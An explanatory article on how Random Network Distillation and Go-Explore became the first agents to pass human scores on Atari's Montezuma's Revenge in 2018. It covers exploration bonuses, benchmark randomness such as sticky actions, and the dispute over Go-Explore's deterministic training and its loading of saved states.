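# The first AI agents to beat Montezuma's Revenge: Random Network Distillation and Go-Explore (2018)

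## The game, its scoring, and what agents had achieved before October 2018

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 Atari 2600 game in which the player steers an explorer, Panama Joe, through a labyrinth of deadly rooms. AI researchers know it as the Atari game on which learning programs made almost no progress for years. In October 2018, OpenAI published an agent (a program that chooses actions in an environment) called Random Network Distillation, which passed the average human score. A month later, Uber AI Labs announced Go-Explore, which scored many times higher, though critics disputed its training conditions. The forecasting site Metaculus made the game part of its test for "weakly general AI". The game rarely awards points, and knowing how it does so helps in judging these results.

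### Rooms, keys and doors

A room is one screen of the game. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, mapped the game as three levels, each a pyramid of 24 rooms. Joe starts each level in the middle of the top row and finishes it by reaching the bottom left room. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues noted in *Go-Explore* (2019) that every level after the third is nearly identical to it, so a good enough player can keep scoring indefinitely.

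Most things in the rooms kill Joe. He dies if he walks off a platform or touches a skull, and he needs good timing to get past laser gates and disappearing bridges. Some rooms stay dark until he finds a torch. Death is less of a setback than it looks, because Joe comes back at the spot where he entered the room and keeps his keys. *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* (2017) points out that a good way to leave the first room is therefore to grab the key and then die on purpose, which puts Joe back at the start, close to the doors.

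The player scores points by collecting keys and gems, killing enemies and opening doors. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) explain in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that a level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, and opening a door uses up the key. Two doors block the way to the final room, so the player must save two keys for them, which means passing easier doors that would give points immediately. An agent that takes every point as soon as it can may use up the keys it needs to reach the next level. Finishing the level requires at least three of the four keys and a visit to at least 15 of the 24 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026).

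### Why random play earns almost nothing

All of that lies beyond the first room, and most early agents never reliably left it. To get the first key, Joe has to climb down a ladder, cross by a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a moving skull and climb a third ladder. The game pays nothing until he touches the key. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting it as a product:

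p(key) = p(down ladder 1) × p(down rope) × p(down ladder 2) × p(over skull) × p(up ladder 3)

Suppose random moves get through each stage one time in ten. They would then get through all five stages once in 100,000 tries, and adding a sixth would make that once in a million. In general, when a reward requires a precise sequence of actions, the time random play needs to find it grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

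An agent typically picks one of 18 joystick actions every four frames (screen images), and the game shows 60 frames a second. Lintunen and Machado count about 70 of these decisions, or steps, between the start and the key. Salimans and Chen found that uniformly random actions produce a reward about once in half a million steps, which means more than nine hours of nonstop play for one key. Burda and colleagues put the rate at one key every few hundred thousand steps and one escape from the room every few million.

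People explore differently. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, observe that a human player's successive moves are related to each other and depend on what is on the screen. Someone who sees a key and a ladder has a plan before scoring any points.

### Reinforcement learning and the exploration problem

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives the current screen and picks an action. The game then returns a new screen and a reward, which here is the number of points the action earned. The agent's policy, the rule that maps screens to actions, is a neural network in these agents. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to reward become more likely.

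Most agents learn to maximise a discounted total of rewards instead of the plain sum:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, points 70 decisions away count for about half their face value, and points 300 decisions away for about 5%. The final score is still the undiscounted sum, but *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents generally score better when they train on the discounted sum. Discounting has a drawback in Montezuma's Revenge, because rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even under optimal play.

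Training needs some reward to work with. If none ever arrives, no action looks better than any other. The agent therefore has to try actions whose value it doesn't know, and choosing which to try is called the exploration problem. A common method is to take the action with the best estimated value most of the time and a random one occasionally. That is enough for Space Invaders, where random shots hit something, but it is nearly useless when the agent must get past five obstacles to reach the first reward. The main alternative is to add an intrinsic reward, a bonus for reaching something new, to the extrinsic reward, which is the game's own points.

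### Three human yardsticks

Researchers compare agents with three very different human scores, so "better than human" is ambiguous unless the score is specified. The average human scores 4,753, an expert scores 34,900, and the world record is 1,219,200. The expert score is about seven times the average, and the record is more than 250 times the average.

The labels "average" and "expert" are also imprecise. In *Observe and Look Further*, Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) used human scores from the older literature as the "average" and their own demonstrator's scores as the "expert". Ecoffet and colleagues call 34,900 the expert mean, but they also give it as the highest score in the expert's demonstrations, which ranged from 32,300 to 34,900. This discrepancy is small compared with the gaps between the benchmarks.

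### Why the benchmark needed added chance

Researchers run Atari games through an emulator package, the Arcade Learning Environment. Neither the original console nor the package had a source of randomness, so each game was deterministic, meaning that the same actions from the start always gave the same result. A program could score well by memorising one good sequence of button presses, without looking at the screen.

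Machado and colleagues illustrated this with an algorithm they call the Brute. It stores the action sequences it has tried, follows the best one so far, and occasionally deviates at random in search of a better one. Repeating stored actions does not show skill at Atari games, but in an earlier evaluation the Brute had beaten the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games.

The usual remedy was random no-ops, which make the agent sit idle for a random number of moves, up to 30, at the start of each game. Since hazards run on timers, the delay shifts their timing and a single memorised sequence fails. But the game is still deterministic after the delay, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well.

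Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions instead. At every frame, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action in place of the new one, which makes it stochastic (partly random) throughout. A memorised script with twenty changes of action would run exactly on time only about once in 300 attempts, but an agent that reacts to the screen can correct for repeated actions. In the game Asterix, sticky actions cut the Brute's average score from 6,909 to 308, while the score of DQN, a standard learning agent, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the effect to a person holding a button slightly too long, which games designed for people can tolerate. Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions for training as well as testing, and the later dispute over Go-Explore was about whether to use them in training.

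The definition of an episode also affects scores. Bellemare and colleagues trained one agent on Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions under two definitions. It averaged 142.5 points after 200 million frames when each lost life ended the episode, and 1,127 when only "game over" did.

### The record without outside help

DQN, the deep Q-network that DeepMind published in 2015, was the first algorithm to reach human-level play on a large share of Atari games. According to OpenAI's announcement of Random Network Distillation, Montezuma's Revenge was the only game on which DQN got 0% of the average human score. Its successors often did no better. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that another well-known algorithm, A3C, consistently scored zero when trained for more than 200 million frames, and that the agent's moves tended to kill it almost at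 once. In 2026, Lintunen and Machado still listed scores of zero for DQN and two stronger descendants, Rainbow and IQN.

Burda and colleagues doubt that this was purely a failure to explore, since even random play sometimes finds the key. At four frames per decision, 200 million frames is 50 million decisions, in which random play would reach the key roughly 100 times. So the agents also failed to learn from such rare rewards.

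Training at a larger scale helped a little. Agents such as Ape-X and IMPALA, which learn from many copies of the game at once, reached about 2,500 points with no exploration bonus. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, such results took up to 22 billion frames of training, or over eleven years of play. None of these agents solved the first level.

The big step came in 2016 from count-based exploration. In a small world, one can count the visits to each state and pay a bonus that shrinks as the count grows. On Atari the plain count is useless, because almost no screen comes up twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced it with a pseudo-count. They trained a model that assigns a probability to each screen, given all the screens so far, and measured how much that probability rises after one more occurrence. If the probability is ρ before and ρ′ after, the pseudo-count is

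N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A screen whose probability rises from 1/100 to 2/101 has a pseudo-count of 1, and one whose probability rises from 50/100 to 51/101 has a pseudo-count of 50. Because the model generalises between similar screens, a screen can have a pseudo-count above zero even if the agent has never seen that exact image. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count, so it was 0.5 for a completely new screen and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100.

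After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms, and the same agent without it had visited two. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points at 50 million frames and 3,439 at 100 million, and one run consistently scored 6,600. OpenAI gives its average as about 3,700. That figure appears to come from a rerun by Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues in *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017). They averaged the maximum scores from three runs, so the figure somewhat overstates the agent's typical score. The agent's best run beat the average human's 4,753, but its mean score, the measure used in the 2018 claim of passing human performance, did not.

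Ostrovski and colleagues found that on the hardest games, the bonus and a change to the learning target each did little alone but together produced rapid progress. The change mixed in the total reward that the agent actually went on to collect, which carries the effect of a distant reward back to earlier actions faster. According to Burda and colleagues, several other exploration methods matched these scores over the next two years, but none exceeded them.

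### Demonstrations, emulator access and the backward algorithm

Much higher scores existed by mid-2018, but they came from agents with outside help, and the later claims of being first leave them out. One kind of help is access to the emulator's internal state. Some researchers read the game's memory to build exploration bonuses by hand, and even so stayed below the average human. (Bellemare and colleagues read the memory too, but only to map where their agent had been.)

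Other agents learned from human demonstrations, which largely remove the need to explore. Salimans and Chen list scores of 4,740 for DQfD, a version of DQN that learns from recorded human play; 29,384 for its larger successor, Ape-X DQfD; and 41,098 for an agent trained to reach the same states as a player in a YouTube video. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2019) notes that two of the 2018 projects each claimed to be the first to solve the whole first level.

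Salimans and Chen themselves used both kinds of help. Their method, which later authors call the backward algorithm, needs one recorded demonstration and state restoration (the ability to save the emulator's full state and load it later). The agent starts near the end of the demonstration. To learn to get the first key, it starts right in front of the key, where a single jump earns the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this easily. Once the agent succeeds often enough, the algorithm moves the starting point slightly back, to halfway up the last ladder, then to just before the skull, then to the rope, and so on until the agent plays from the true start. At each stage the agent has only a short new stretch to learn, because it can already play the rest.

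Salimans and Chen use a borrowed toy problem, the blind cliff walk, to show how many steps this saves. The agent must choose correctly between two actions N times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Random play needs about 2^N steps to find the reward. If the starting point instead moves back from the reward one position at a time, the agent needs about N steps for each of N positions, or N² in all. For N = 20, that is about 400 steps instead of roughly a million.

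The agent has to match or beat the demonstration's score from the current starting point, but it can do better because it doesn't have to copy the demonstration. In the full game, the starting point moved back whenever at least 20% of attempts met that requirement. Salimans and Chen, who describe themselves as novices, made the demonstration with a tool that let them rewind their mistakes, and it scored 71,500. The trained agent scored 74,500. It picked up extra diamonds and exploited a key that reappears after a while, a feature its makers hadn't known about. Training took 128 graphics processors two weeks and about 50 billion frames, too much to repeat, so nobody knows how consistent the result was.

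The trained network was also fragile. It still reached the demonstration's score in most games with random no-ops, but averaged 10,000 points with sticky actions.

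## Random Network Distillation, the first to pass the average human score

Burda and colleagues wanted an exploration bonus that they could compute efficiently for many copies of a game at once, which was difficult with pseudo-counts. Their method, Random Network Distillation (RND), measures how unfamiliar a screen is by how badly one neural network predicts another's output for it, so it needs no counts.

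### How the bonus works

Two networks work alongside the policy. The target network f starts with random weights, and training never changes them. It converts any screen x into a list of numbers, which mean nothing in themselves. The predictor network f̂ trains on the screens the agent visits, and its task is to produce the same numbers as the target. (Distillation is the usual word for training one network to copy another.) The intrinsic reward for reaching screen x is the squared gap between the two lists:

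i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Suppose the lists are only two numbers long. For a new screen, the target gives (0.2, −1.0) and the predictor gives (0.5, −0.6), so the bonus is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After training on similar screens, the predictor gives (0.23, −0.96), and the bonus falls to 0.0025. The bonus is largest in places the agent has rarely visited and shrinks as the agent keeps returning to them.

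The bonus would vanish everywhere if the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible screen, including ones the agent has never seen. Burda and colleagues checked for this with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and varied the share of the other digit. The error on new images of that digit was high when the predictor had seen few examples and fell as it saw more, so training on zeros alone did not teach it to copy the target in general.

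Burda and colleagues also plotted the bonus over the first game in which an agent picked up the torch. It jumped when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or got past a difficult obstacle, and it jumped most when the agent took the torch.

### The noisy-TV problem

Earlier "curiosity" methods had also rewarded agents for prediction errors, usually by having a network predict the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action. This causes problems when the next screen is partly random. If a television is showing static, for example, the network can never learn to predict the next image, so the bonus never fades and the agent keeps watching. OpenAI demonstrated this by putting a curious agent in a maze with a television that played random channels.

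A network's prediction can be wrong because it has seen too few similar cases, because the outcome is random, because it lacks the information or capacity to get it right, or because training failed to find the best fit. Only a shortage of similar cases indicates novelty. RND was meant to rule out randomness and missing information. The target always gives the same output for a given screen, and the predictor sees that same screen. The predictor is also capable of matching the target because the two networks have similar designs.

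Sticky actions in Montezuma's Revenge create a problem similar to the one with the television. When Joe stands at the edge of a room, a model that predicts the next screen cannot predict with certainty whether one more step will take him across, because the game may repeat his previous action instead of the one the agent chose.

### Two rewards under different rules

RND trains its policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that shifts the policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. To know what to expect, the algorithm needs a value estimate, which is a forecast of the discounted reward still to come. RND keeps two of them, V_E for game points and V_I for the bonus, and adds them:

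V = V_E + V_I

This is valid because the discounted total of two reward streams is the sum of their separate totals. Calculating the totals separately also allows different rules for each stream.

One of those rules concerns "game over". The forecast of game points stops there, because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose, and repeat this forever. The forecast of the bonus continues into the next game. Burda and colleagues give the example of a player, Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If "game over" wiped out everything she could still discover, she would be too cautious to try. In fact, she loses only the time it takes to play back to the same spot.

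The streams also use different discount factors. A reward 300 steps away keeps about 5% of its value with a factor of 0.99 per step and about 74% with 0.999. When Burda and colleagues used 0.999 for game points and kept 0.99 for the bonus, scores improved greatly. Raising the bonus's factor to 0.999 as well made scores worse.

Foresight may not explain the improvement. A reward of one point per step adds up to 100 at a discount factor of 0.99 but to 1,000 at 0.999, so the change also gives game points more weight relative to the bonus. In the version submitted to the ICLR conference, Burda and colleagues conceded that they could not separate the two effects without many more runs.

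RND also depends on scaling its inputs and its bonus. The target network's weights are frozen, so it cannot adapt to badly scaled screens, and its output would hardly vary from one screen to the next. RND therefore subtracts each pixel's running average, divides by its standard deviation, and clips the result to between -5 and 5. It also rescales the bonus, because prediction errors shrink during training. According to OpenAI, small details like these made the difference between an agent that never left the first room and one that could finish the level. One bug let the forecast of game points continue past "game over", and the researchers found it only because the forecast looked suspiciously periodic.

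### What the agents scored

In the standard experiment, the agent played 128 games in parallel. In each round of training, it made 128 decisions in every game, then updated its policy and predictor. At four frames per decision, 30,000 rounds came to 1.97 billion frames. Sticky actions were on during both training and scoring, and a game could last at most 18,000 frames, or five minutes.

The results include three kinds of score that are easy to confuse. The mean is the average game score at the end of each training run, averaged across several runs. The best run's mean is the end-of-training average for the most successful run alone. The best game is the highest score in a single playthrough.

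| Agent | Parallel games | Frames | Mean | Best run's mean | Best game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 128 | 1.97 billion | 2,497 | – | – |
| PPO with next-screen prediction | 128 | 1.97 billion | 400 | – | – |
| RND | 128 | 1.97 billion | 8,152 | – | – |
| RND, longer training | 32 | 1.6 billion | 7,570 | – | 17,500 |
| RND, large scale | 1,024 | about 16 billion | 10,070 | 14,415 | – |

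All three RND means are above the average human score of 4,753 but far below the expert score of 34,900. The best single game reached only half the expert score.

The next-screen agent is the most informative comparison because Burda and colleagues changed only the prediction task. It had to predict the target's output for the next screen instead of the current one. The agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, where sticky actions made each crossing unpredictable. It scored far less than PPO with no bonus.

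Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, with no reward for game points. These agents still consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms, and one run found 21. In four of five runs with the most successful settings, the best game reached 6,700 points. The agents scored because keys and doors lead to new rooms, but nothing rewarded them for collecting points once doing so became familiar, and their scores went up and down. They explored better when the bonus continued past "game over". When game points were added back, continuing the bonus still increased the number of rooms found but made little difference to the mean score.

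Running more games in parallel helped. Each increase gave the policy more experience per update. To isolate that effect, the researchers discarded enough of the predictor's data to keep it learning at the same pace, so the bonus faded no faster and the policy had more chances to exploit it before it disappeared. OpenAI counted nine runs with 1,024 games, and each found between 20 and 22 rooms.

The 17,500 points came from the smaller experiment with 32 games. One of its ten runs visited all 24 rooms during training and finished the first level once. OpenAI's statement that RND "periodically finds all 24 rooms and solves the first level" makes this very rare result sound more frequent than it was.

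### Was it the first?

In their conference abstract, Burda and colleagues limit the claim to methods that use neither demonstrations nor the game's underlying state. Agents trained on human demonstrations had already scored several times the human average.

Even within that limit, RND had a rival, an anonymous ICLR submission that OpenAI mentioned in a footnote to its announcement. OpenAI said the submission also exceeded human performance, "though not to the same extent". The footnote also appears in Brain Networks Laboratory's *[OpenAI] Reinforcement Learning with Prediction-Based Rewards* (2018), a copy dated 1 November, so it was not a later correction.

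OpenAI did not name the submission, but it was very probably contingency-aware exploration, or CoEX. This method learns which part of the screen the agent controls by training a network to infer the agent's action from how the screen changed. It then counts visits to each combination of the agent's position, type of room and points collected so far, and gives the agent a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit. The CoEX researchers described RND as concurrent work, and like RND, their method used no demonstrations or emulator state.

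The strongest CoEX agent, PPO+CoEX, reached a peak mean of 11,618 over three runs of two billion frames with sticky actions, which is higher than any RND mean in the table. But that experiment copied RND's setup, so it presumably came later. The main CoEX experiments used an older learning algorithm and random no-ops, and OpenAI had probably seen only those. If so, two groups independently passed the average human score at about the same time, and RND can fairly be called first only jointly with CoEX.

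*Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018), Uber's announcement of Go-Explore, gave the previous best as an average of 11,347 and a maximum of 17,500, and credited both to RND. The 11,347 comes from RND's anonymous ICLR submission, though it is easy to mistake for a CoEX score. In that submission, a policy without memory, which saw only the last few frames, averaged 11,347 over three runs. A recurrent policy, which carries information forward from earlier screens, averaged the 8,152 in the table. The 17,500 came from a single game by a recurrent policy in a different experiment, so no single agent achieved both scores.

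Burda and colleagues could not reproduce the score of 11,347. For the version they released in October, they repeated the memoryless setting with ten new runs and found a large discrepancy. They suspected that a few early choices, such as whether to leave the first room to the left or the right, decide how a whole run turns out, so averages over a few runs are unreliable. Changes to their code may also have contributed. In the new runs, the recurrent policy did better than the memoryless one at every scale, and they asked others to compare against those results. The finding about discount factors came from the older, memoryless runs and deserves the same caution. The error did not undermine Uber's comparison, since it gave Go-Explore a higher score to beat than RND's reproducible scores would have.

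### How much the bonus itself contributed

Later work tested the bonus separately from the rest of OpenAI's system. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) attached several exploration bonuses to the same learning agent, Rainbow, and tuned each on Montezuma's Revenge. The pseudo-count from 2016 matched the newer bonuses and reached about 5,000 points within 200 million frames, a tenth of RND's usual training. The test used RND's prediction error without its other techniques, so the complete method may still have been better than pseudo-counts. But the results suggest that much of the jump in 2018 came from the surrounding algorithm and the amount of training.

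### Is RND immune to noise?

OpenAI wrote that its design choices "make RND immune to the noisy-TV problem." This seems right for the randomness in Montezuma's Revenge. A sticky action at a doorway leaves Joe on one side or the other, and the agent soon knows both screens well, so neither gives much reward. Television static is harder because nearly every image is new. The target network's output for each image is fixed, but the predictor may need to train on a great many images before its error falls on new ones.

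Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still describe robust exploration around such noise as an open problem. They place RND among the methods that need massive amounts of data before they can filter noise out. Noise therefore dominates the early exploration, which is a serious problem when experience is hard to collect, but less so for an agent that plays two billion frames.

Their alternative, Learning Progress Monitoring, pays the agent for improvement instead of error. One network predicts the next screen. A second network estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the difference:

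reward = expected log error before the update − log error after it

If the expected log error was 2.0 and the updated network's is 1.4, the agent receives a reward of 0.6. With static, the error is about the same before and after the update, so the agent receives roughly no reward however long it watches. Hou and colleagues use the second network because comparing single predictions is too erratic. An old prediction can be accurate by chance, which makes the reward negative even though the model has learned something. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, their reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

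They tested the method against RND and other baselines on noisy digit images, a 3D maze and Atari games. Its reward settled faster, and its agents explored more of the maze and scored higher on Atari. Burda and colleagues had known of earlier methods that reward improvement, but had rejected them as too computationally demanding to run at scale.

### Keys, skulls and other games

The need to save keys, not noise, kept RND from finishing the first level. An agent must save two of the four keys for the last two of the six doors, but it gets no immediate reward for walking past an easier door while holding a key.

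In principle the bonus could make up for this, because the rooms behind the last doors are new. But the agent reaches them only after a long detour, and the discount factor of 0.99 greatly shrinks a bonus that far away. Burda and colleagues found that the incentive to save keys was too weak and that their agent rarely stumbled on the strategy. They concluded that RND can handle local exploration, such as whether to touch or avoid an object, but not global exploration, which requires coordinated decisions over a long period.

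Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it would jump back and forth over a moving skull, step in and out between laser gates, or get on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments remain rare for the agent because they are hard to survive, so they continue to earn it a bonus when safer places no longer do.

RND's results on five other hard Atari games were mixed. It beat the average human on Gravitar and Venture, although PPO also did so on Gravitar without any bonus. On Private Eye, RND scored far higher than PPO but reached only about an eighth of the average human score. On Solaris, the bonus made no clear difference. On Pitfall, RND never found a positive reward and finished with a mean score of −3, compared with 6,464 for the average human. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet and colleagues attributed such failures partly to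 agents losing the way back to promising places they had already found.

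## Go-Explore, its scores, and the dispute over how they were reached

The Uber team blamed the failures of bonus-driven agents on two problems, which they named detachment and derailment. They designed Go-Explore to avoid both.

### Detachment and derailment

Detachment means losing track of a promising place to explore. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine an agent that starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, wanders into the east maze, and uses up all the bonus there. It should now finish the west maze, but the way back leads through familiar corridors that no longer offer any bonus. The agent has probably also forgotten the route, because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones.

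Derailment happens when random moves stop an agent from getting back to a place it is trying to revisit. Learning agents take some random actions to find new things, and they keep doing so while retracing a known route. If 5% of an agent's moves are random, it gets through 100 moves without a random one only about once in 170 attempts. Many random moves are harmless, but one beside a skull or a laser gate can kill Joe.

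Ecoffet and colleagues offer both ideas as hypotheses. Their evidence is indirect. An algorithm that avoids the two problems scored far higher than earlier agents, but it also had help that those agents lacked.

### Exploring from an archive

Go-Explore works in two phases. The first looks for high-scoring ways through the game and involves no neural network at all. It builds an archive of cells, each of which is a group of similar game states that the algorithm treats as one place. The archive begins with only the opening state, and the algorithm then repeats four steps:

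1. Choose a cell from the archive. Every cell has some chance, but the algorithm favours cells that it has rarely visited or that recently led to new ones.
2. Return to the cell by loading the emulator state saved there.
3. Take random actions for 100 decisions, or until the game ends. Each decision has a 95% chance of repeating the previous action.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and update old ones if this attempt found a better way to reach them.

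Because of the 95% rule, Joe repeats each action for about 20 decisions on average, or a little over a second, instead of jittering in place.

For each cell, the archive stores the actions that led there from the start, the emulator state, the score and the length of the route. A new route replaces the old one if it has a higher score, or the same score in fewer steps. The stored routes to cells further on stay the same, because they continued from a slightly different state within the cell and their later actions might not work from the new one.

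Ecoffet and colleagues compare bonus-driven agents to someone searching a house with a flashlight, who can lose track of rooms outside the beam. Go-Explore is more like turning on the lights in one room, then in the rooms next to it, and so on through the house.

The results depend heavily on what counts as the same cell. The simpler definition shrinks each screen to an 11-by-8-pixel greyscale image with eight shades, and screens that then look identical belong to the same cell. The other definition uses domain knowledge, meaning information about this particular game. Its cells combine Joe's position on a coarse grid, the room, the level and the rooms where he found the keys he is holding. Hand-written code reads all this from the screen. In the November 2018 version, the cells recorded how many keys he held but not where he found them.

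In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues ran the first phase 100 times with the shrunken images. After 1.2 billion frames, 57 runs had finished the first level and one had also finished the second. Runs that finished the first level needed 640 million frames on average to do so, which took about 11 hours on a single machine with 22 processor cores. The 50 runs with domain knowledge took 58 million frames and less than an hour to finish the first level, and all of them finished at least seven levels.

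### The treasure-room bug

The first phase also turned up a little-known bug, the "treasure room curse". Each level ends in a treasure room, and the game normally moves Joe to the next level after a short time. A particular sequence of actions lets him stay in the room indefinitely while gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing.

Of the 57 runs that used shrunken images and finished the first level, 51 had a top-scoring route that exploited the bug. Before choosing solutions for the second phase, Ecoffet and colleagues discarded routes that triggered the bug, so the final agents did not learn from them. The average top score in the first phase, 57,439, probably still includes points from the bug. The runs with domain knowledge exploited it less because they favoured cells on the highest level reached so far and were less likely to stay in old treasure rooms.

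### Turning a solution into a policy

A route from the first phase is a fixed list of button presses, which fails as soon as randomness shifts the timing. The second phase, robustification, trains a neural network to achieve the same score with randomness added to the game. This phase uses Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm, with demonstrations from Go-Explore's first phase instead of from a person.

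Learning from a single demonstration worked in only 40% of attempts, so Ecoffet and colleagues changed the algorithm to learn from ten at once, each from a different first-phase run. All five training runs without domain knowledge then succeeded, as did all five with it. This second phase required more computation than the first, with each run taking more than four billion frames and about two and a half days.

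The agents with domain knowledge learned from routes that stopped at the end of level 3. These routes scored between 35,200 and 51,900. Salimans and Chen's human demonstration scored higher, at 71,500, but never finished level 3. Since the later levels are nearly identical, an agent that can finish level 3 can keep going, and these agents finished 50 levels on average.

### The scores

Uber published four sets of results in just over two months. The first three come from Stanley and Clune's announcement and its two updates, and the last comes from *Go-Explore*. In every row, the first phase ran in a deterministic game.

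| Date | Chance in robustification | Chance in testing | Mean without domain knowledge | Mean with domain knowledge | Best game reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 November 2018 | No-ops | No-ops | 35,410 | 469,209 | Over 2 million |
| 3 December 2018 | No-ops | Sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 | – |
| 12 December 2018 | Sticky actions | Sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 | – |
| January 2019 | Both | Both | 43,763 | 666,474 | 18,003,200 |

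The rows for 26 November and 3 December show the same networks under different tests. With sticky actions, the mean score fell by 45% for the networks without domain knowledge and by 85% for those with it, so the networks had relied heavily on exact timing. Retraining with sticky actions recovered nearly all of the loss without domain knowledge and much of the loss with it.

The lowest score in the table is well above the average of 11,347 that Uber gave for RND. The 2019 mean without domain knowledge also beats the human expert's 34,900. No mean reaches the world record of 1,219,200, but some individual games did, with domain knowledge and an extended time limit. In the best of these games, the agent finished 1,441 levels and played for the equivalent of 28.7 hours before losing its last life.

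Time limits also complicate the comparison with RND. Go-Explore's games could normally last 400,000 frames, or nearly two hours, while RND's ended after five minutes. This can't explain the whole gap in scores, because at the pace of its best game, Go-Explore would have scored about 52,000 in five minutes.

### Training without chance

Alex Irpan set out the main objections in *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore* on 27 November 2018, the day after the announcement. MIT Technology Review reported his criticism in *Uber has cracked two classic 80s video games* and described him as a Google engineer working on machine learning and robotics.

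The most serious objection was that Go-Explore found its solutions in a deterministic version of the game. RND faced the randomness of sticky actions throughout its training, yet Uber compared the two scores directly.

Irpan thought the fairness of this depended on the benchmark's purpose. When a program beats the best humans at chess or Go, few people mind if it exploits the rules of the game. Other benchmarks are easy to solve using what is already known about them, and researchers deliberately withhold that knowledge to test whether a general method can succeed without it. Irpan considered most reinforcement learning benchmarks, including this one, closer to the second kind. He accepted that Uber had solved Montezuma's Revenge under some definition, but said this was not the problem he had wanted solved.

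In their update of 3 December, Stanley and Clune replied that many real tasks allow training in a simulator. Robots often learn in simulation first, because learning on the machine itself is slow and can damage it. A simulator can run without randomness, and only the finished policy has to cope with the real world. Stanley and Clune also acknowledged that some tasks have no simulator, and proposed two versions of the benchmark, one with randomness only in testing and one with randomness in training as well. They had not tested Go-Explore on the second, harder version, and wrote that RND held the record on it.

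CoEX, the agent in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), may already have scored slightly higher in RND's setup by then. Either way, Go-Explore held no record under those rules. Its scores show that it is a very effective way to solve the game when deterministic training is allowed, but not that it explores better than RND under RND's conditions.

Irpan also doubted that adding randomness afterwards would always work. He imagined an archer with two targets, a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a wide one worth 50. Without wind, the tiny bullseye is the better choice. Suppose that in strong wind the archer hits the tiny one 10% of the time and the wide one 80% of the time. Aiming at the tiny one then averages 10 points per shot and aiming at the wide one averages 40, but an algorithm that searched for solutions without wind will produce only demonstrations of hitting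 the tiny one.

Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with the example of crossing a busy highway. In a deterministic world, Go-Explore could find a perfectly timed run through the traffic and prefer it to a longer but safe route over a bridge. They suggest giving the second phase more demonstrations, some of which might use the bridge. The problem does not seem to have been serious in Montezuma's Revenge, where every run with ten demonstrations succeeded. It would be worse in a game such as poker, where no sequence of actions reliably leads to a pair of aces.

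### Loading saved states

Go-Explore could also return Joe to any place it had already reached without playing its way there, whereas RND had to start from the beginning after every "game over". Irpan considered this a very large advantage for Go-Explore, citing research on simulated robots in which starting from a wider range of states helped more than almost any change to the learning algorithm.

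Stanley and Clune had said in the announcement that loading states was only a way to save time. In a deterministic game, replaying the stored actions leads to the same place. Loading the state instead let them finish the first level 45 times faster.

The first phase could work without state restoration, but it would have been much less efficient. If the factor of 45 applies to frames and to the 2019 runs with shrunken images, finishing the first level without restoration would have taken about 29 billion frames, compared with 16 billion for RND's largest training run.

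The reply also leaves out the second phase, in which the backward algorithm loads saved states to start the agent partway through a demonstration. Irpan noticed this use of saved states too. Both phases of Go-Explore therefore relied on an ability that RND never used.

Go-Explore loaded saved states and removed randomness, two kinds of help that can be used separately. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, load saved states but keep sticky actions on in both phases. They note that loading saved states is easy in simulation but often impractical on physical machines.

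### Testing with no-ops only

Go-Explore's first results were tested with random no-ops, while RND had been both trained and tested with sticky actions. Irpan thought this was a flaw, but one that retraining the second phase would easily fix. Stanley and Clune replied that no-ops had been the usual test since at least 2015 and that they had not known of a shift away from them. They agreed that sticky actions were the more demanding test and published retrained scores on 12 December. This settled the objection, and the 2019 results used both no-ops and sticky actions.

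### Knowledge of the game

The announcement led with the scores of over 2 million and the average above 400,000, which depended on domain knowledge. In the 2019 figures, domain knowledge raised the mean score about 15-fold. Irpan considered this a minor issue that had more to do with how Uber presented the results. The same announcement included the scores without domain knowledge, which still beat RND's.

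Stanley and Clune stressed that the extra information was easy to obtain and was used only to organise the archive. The final network took only the screen as input. Ecoffet and colleagues added that a human demonstration helps more, because it gives the agent a solution.

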